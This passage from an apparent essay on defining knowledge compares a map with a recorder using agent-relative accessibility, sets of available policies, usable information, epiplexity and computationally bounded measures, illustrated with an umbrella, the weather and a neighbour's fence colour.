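In another reply to Flint, Charlie Steiner suggested that people count the map as knowledge because they expect somebody in its surroundings to be able to read it. On this view, we can't tell whether the map is knowledge from the arrangement of its atoms alone. We also need a model of the agents who might come across it.

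A further comment proposed making the definition relative to an agent. A parchment holds accessible knowledge of a coastline for a helmsman to the extent that he can make his steering depend on the coastline by looking only at the parchment. To show that he is actually using it, the comment listed these conditions:

- changing the parchment would change how he steers;
- without the parchment, he would reach his destination from fewer starting conditions;
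- seeing the coast as well as the parchment would help him little;
- seeing the coast without the parchment would help him a lot.

This makes the map more accessible than a disk with 10,000 hours of video taken from ships. Watching the video without a break would take more than 400 days, and the helmsman can't steer by it until he has extracted the coastline. An encrypted copy would be even less accessible.

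A map that the helmsman could use but doesn't is a harder case. The comment suggested that such a map is accessible if a small change, such as carrying it on board, would lead him to use it. But a helmsman bound for another part of the world wouldn't use the map even if it were on board. He would use it only if his goal changed, and the comment left this problem unsolved.

### Knowledge as a set of available policies

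Another definition, which uses no utility function, is that an agent knows a fact if it is free to make its actions depend on that fact.

A policy gives an action for each state. Let P be the set of policies that the agent could carry out. A fact assigns a value φ(ω) to each state ω, and so divides the states into groups. For each value f of the fact, choose any policy c(f) from P. These choices combine into a conditional policy, which works like an "if" statement in a computer program:

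p(ω) = c(φ(ω))(ω)

In each state, the agent looks up the fact's value and follows the policy chosen for that value. The agent knows the fact if P contains every such conditional policy.

Suppose the only states are rain and dry weather, and the woman can take her umbrella or leave it. The table shows whether she knows the weather, depending on which policies she could carry out.

| Policies available | Does she know the weather? |
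|---|---|
| Always take it; always leave it | No |
| The same two, and take it only in rain | No |
| The same three, and take it only in dry weather | Yes |
| Always take it | Yes |

With only the first two policies, she can't combine "take it" for rain with "leave it" for dry weather. Adding that combination gives her the best policy for staying dry, but she still doesn't count as knowing the weather, because she can't leave it when it rains and take it when it's dry. The definition requires that she can act on the fact in every way her other options allow, including ways that work against her own goal.

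The last row is a problem for Flint's purposes. An agent with only one policy, such as a rock, trivially counts as knowing every fact, because every conditional policy built from that policy is the policy itself. A commenter suggested excluding such agents by also requiring that, for any two values of the fact, some available policy acts differently in a state with one value than in a state with the other.

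The definition also implies that an agent can't know its own action if it has at least two actions and can choose either of them in any state. If it knew its action, it could carry out the policy of taking the second action exactly when it takes the first, which is a contradiction. Mutual information gives the opposite result, since every object has the maximum possible mutual information with itself.

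An agent can also know a fact in part. She might know only a coarser fact, such as whether it is wet outside, and not whether it is raining or snowing. Her window might sometimes be too foggy to show anything, or she might rely on a forecast that is occasionally wrong. She might learn the weather after choosing her shoes but before deciding about the umbrella, in which case she can combine only policies that agree about the shoes. Or she might have to use an action to find out, such as opening the curtains.

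The kind of partial knowledge closest to the recorder involves thinking time. Suppose the woman has a recording from which she can work out either the weather or the colour of the fence before she leaves, but not both. She can carry out six policies about the umbrella: two that ignore the recording, two that depend on the weather and two that depend on the colour. Someone who simply sees the weather can carry out only four of these. Yet the woman doesn't know the weather, as that person does, because she can't follow the policy of taking the umbrella only if it is raining and the fence is red.

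This definition can rank the map above the recorder if the policies an agent "could" carry out are only those it has time to work out. If they also include policies it lacks the time to work out, the two rank equally again. The proposal deliberately leaves the meaning of "could" open, so what Flint's vacuum cleaner knows depends on how someone decides what the machine could have done.

Someone who sees only the colour of the fence can make her actions depend on it as freely as someone who sees only the weather can act on the weather. The definition has no utility function to favour one fact over the other, so it doesn't make the fence irrelevant.

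### Usable information

Xu and colleagues measure information relative to what an observer can do with it. They start with a set V of permitted predictors, each of which turns an observation X into probabilities for some target Y. The set might contain every program that runs quickly enough, or only very simple formulas. The observer must be free to ignore X, so if a predictor in V gives certain probabilities for some observation, V must also contain a predictor that gives those same probabilities for every observation.

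A predictor pays a penalty of −log₂ p when it gave probability p to the answer that turns out to be true. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average penalty that any permitted predictor can achieve with the observation, and H_V(Y) the lowest without it. The usable information that X provides about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information.

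Suppose, for example, that the observer has a record with two entries but may use only one to make a prediction. The next table gives the usable information in each of the two records from the fence cipher.

| Target | Record of parity and colour | Record of weather and colour |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Colour | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Parity | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Ordinary mutual information is 1 bit in all six cases, because either record determines all three facts. But this observer can't use the first record to predict the weather, because neither parity nor colour alone changes the probability of rain. Replacing the parity entry with the weather creates one bit of usable information about the weather without any new observation.

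This breaks the usual principle that processing can't make a signal more informative. *Beyond Blackwell* (Van Rooyen, 2026) examines how far that principle holds when an agent may use only some decision rules. Processing the signal still can't help the agent if processing it and then applying a permitted rule is itself a permitted rule.

Restrictions on behaviour always meet this condition. For example, a fairness rule may require a doctor's decisions to have the same error rates for two groups of patients. Whether a plan complies depends only on how it treats patients in each state, not on how the doctor reaches her decisions. Limits on computation can violate the condition. In the fence example, working out the weather and then reading it off requires both entries of the first record, which the observer isn't allowed to use. Van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work.

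Xu and colleagues also tested their measure on videos of two moving digits. In one set, the digits moved without randomness, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information. For a limited predictor, though, usable information tended to fall as frames got further apart. The measure could therefore recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart.

In another experiment, relevant to Flint's wish to inspect a machine, they trained representations of personal data to hide a sensitive attribute from one class of neural networks. Other classes could often extract more information about that attribute than the class used in training. So a machine may be able to read something in its own memory that an examiner's tools can't.

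*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses the same measure and describes it as relative to the observer. It also mentions a version for single observations, which can be negative when a predictor would have done better without the input.

If V is what a navigator can do in a few minutes and Y is the shape of the coast, the map provides far more usable information than the recorder. But the fence's colour provides a full bit about itself in both records, because reading it takes almost no work. It provides nothing about the weather, but someone must first choose the weather as the target to make that comparison.

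### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that Xu and colleagues limit the time to make a prediction but not the time to find a good predictor. For instance, a fast program with an RSA private key written into it may count as a permitted predictor, even if nobody could find the key in a lifetime.

Their alternative doesn't require a target. Among all programs that run within a time limit and give probabilities for some data, they choose the one that minimizes

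length of the program + average bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities

The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", which measures how much structure the observer can learn. The remaining bits are its "time-bounded entropy", which measures what still looks random. Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities with neural networks, under a single limit on the combined computation for training and prediction.

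Pure noise has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can give every string the same probability. A simple repeating pattern scores low on both. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from noise. Its output therefore has very high time-bounded entropy, although its ordinary entropy is no greater than the length of the seed.

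One test of this used rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule, where each cell's next colour depends on its own and its neighbours' present colours. Language models had to predict what a row would look like after 48 steps. The models quickly learned one rule, which produces a periodic pattern, and made no progress on another, whose output looks random. They improved slowly but steadily on a third, and only that one had high epiplexity, even though all three rules are about equally short.

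Under this account, an agent gets credit for turning observations into a model, which it wouldn't under mutual information. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Its weights nevertheless store megabytes of information about the game.

Finzi and colleagues also have some evidence that learned structure is useful for new goals. They trained models on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the board followed by the moves. The board-first order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from it did about as well as the others at chess puzzles and considerably better at judging who was ahead. This is one comparison within one game, and they stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular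 task.

Epiplexity also does not always increase with the ability to predict. In another test, models with little computation had to learn many patterns to predict the cells. Above a certain compute budget, a model that worked step by step did better. It probably needed only the short rule, and measured epiplexity fell abruptly. A more capable observer may therefore need to store less structure.

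Finzi and colleagues say that their measure, epiplexity, does not depend on whether the structure is relevant to a given task. If fair coin tosses decide both the weather and the fence's colour each day, long records of either have the same near-zero epiplexity. If the neighbour instead repainted his fence according to an intricate but learnable scheme, the colour would have more structure than the weather, and a definition of knowledge based on structure would rank it higher.

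Researchers in cryptography and quantum theory have studied what observers with limited computation can distinguish. *Entropic measures of quantum information* (2026) traces this approach to a measure that Håstad and colleagues considered in 1999, under which a source counts as random if no efficient test can tell it from a random one. According to *Computational relative entropy* (2025), under standard cryptographic assumptions, two quantum states can be infinitely different by the standard measure but have zero difference for an observer with limited computation. Such measures could exclude marks on a rock that nobody could ever decipher, but they would not exclude the color of a fence, which anyone walking past can see.

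### Limits on computation and limits on goals

Van Rooyen notes that earlier variants of Blackwell's order restrict which decision problems count, while *Beyond Blackwell* restricts which decision rules the agent may use. The two restrictions are independent, and only restricting the decision problems can make the fence's colour irrelevant to someone who can see it.

*Why Finite Intelligence Works in an Infinite World* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example with two independent random bits, which can be labelled weather and colour. An agent sees both bits and must store something before it learns its task, but every possible task concerns only the weather. If the agent stores the colour exactly, along with a weather report that is wrong 10% of the time, its memory holds about 1.53 bits of information, of which only 0.53 are about the weather. The remaining bit records the colour, so no amount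 of computing power would make it useful for any of the tasks.

If a task about the colour became possible, that bit would be useful at once, even to an agent with very little computing power. But if the neighbour hid his fence and published only an encrypted description of its colour, limits on computation would in practice prevent anyone without the key from using the colour, including the buyer who needs matching paint.
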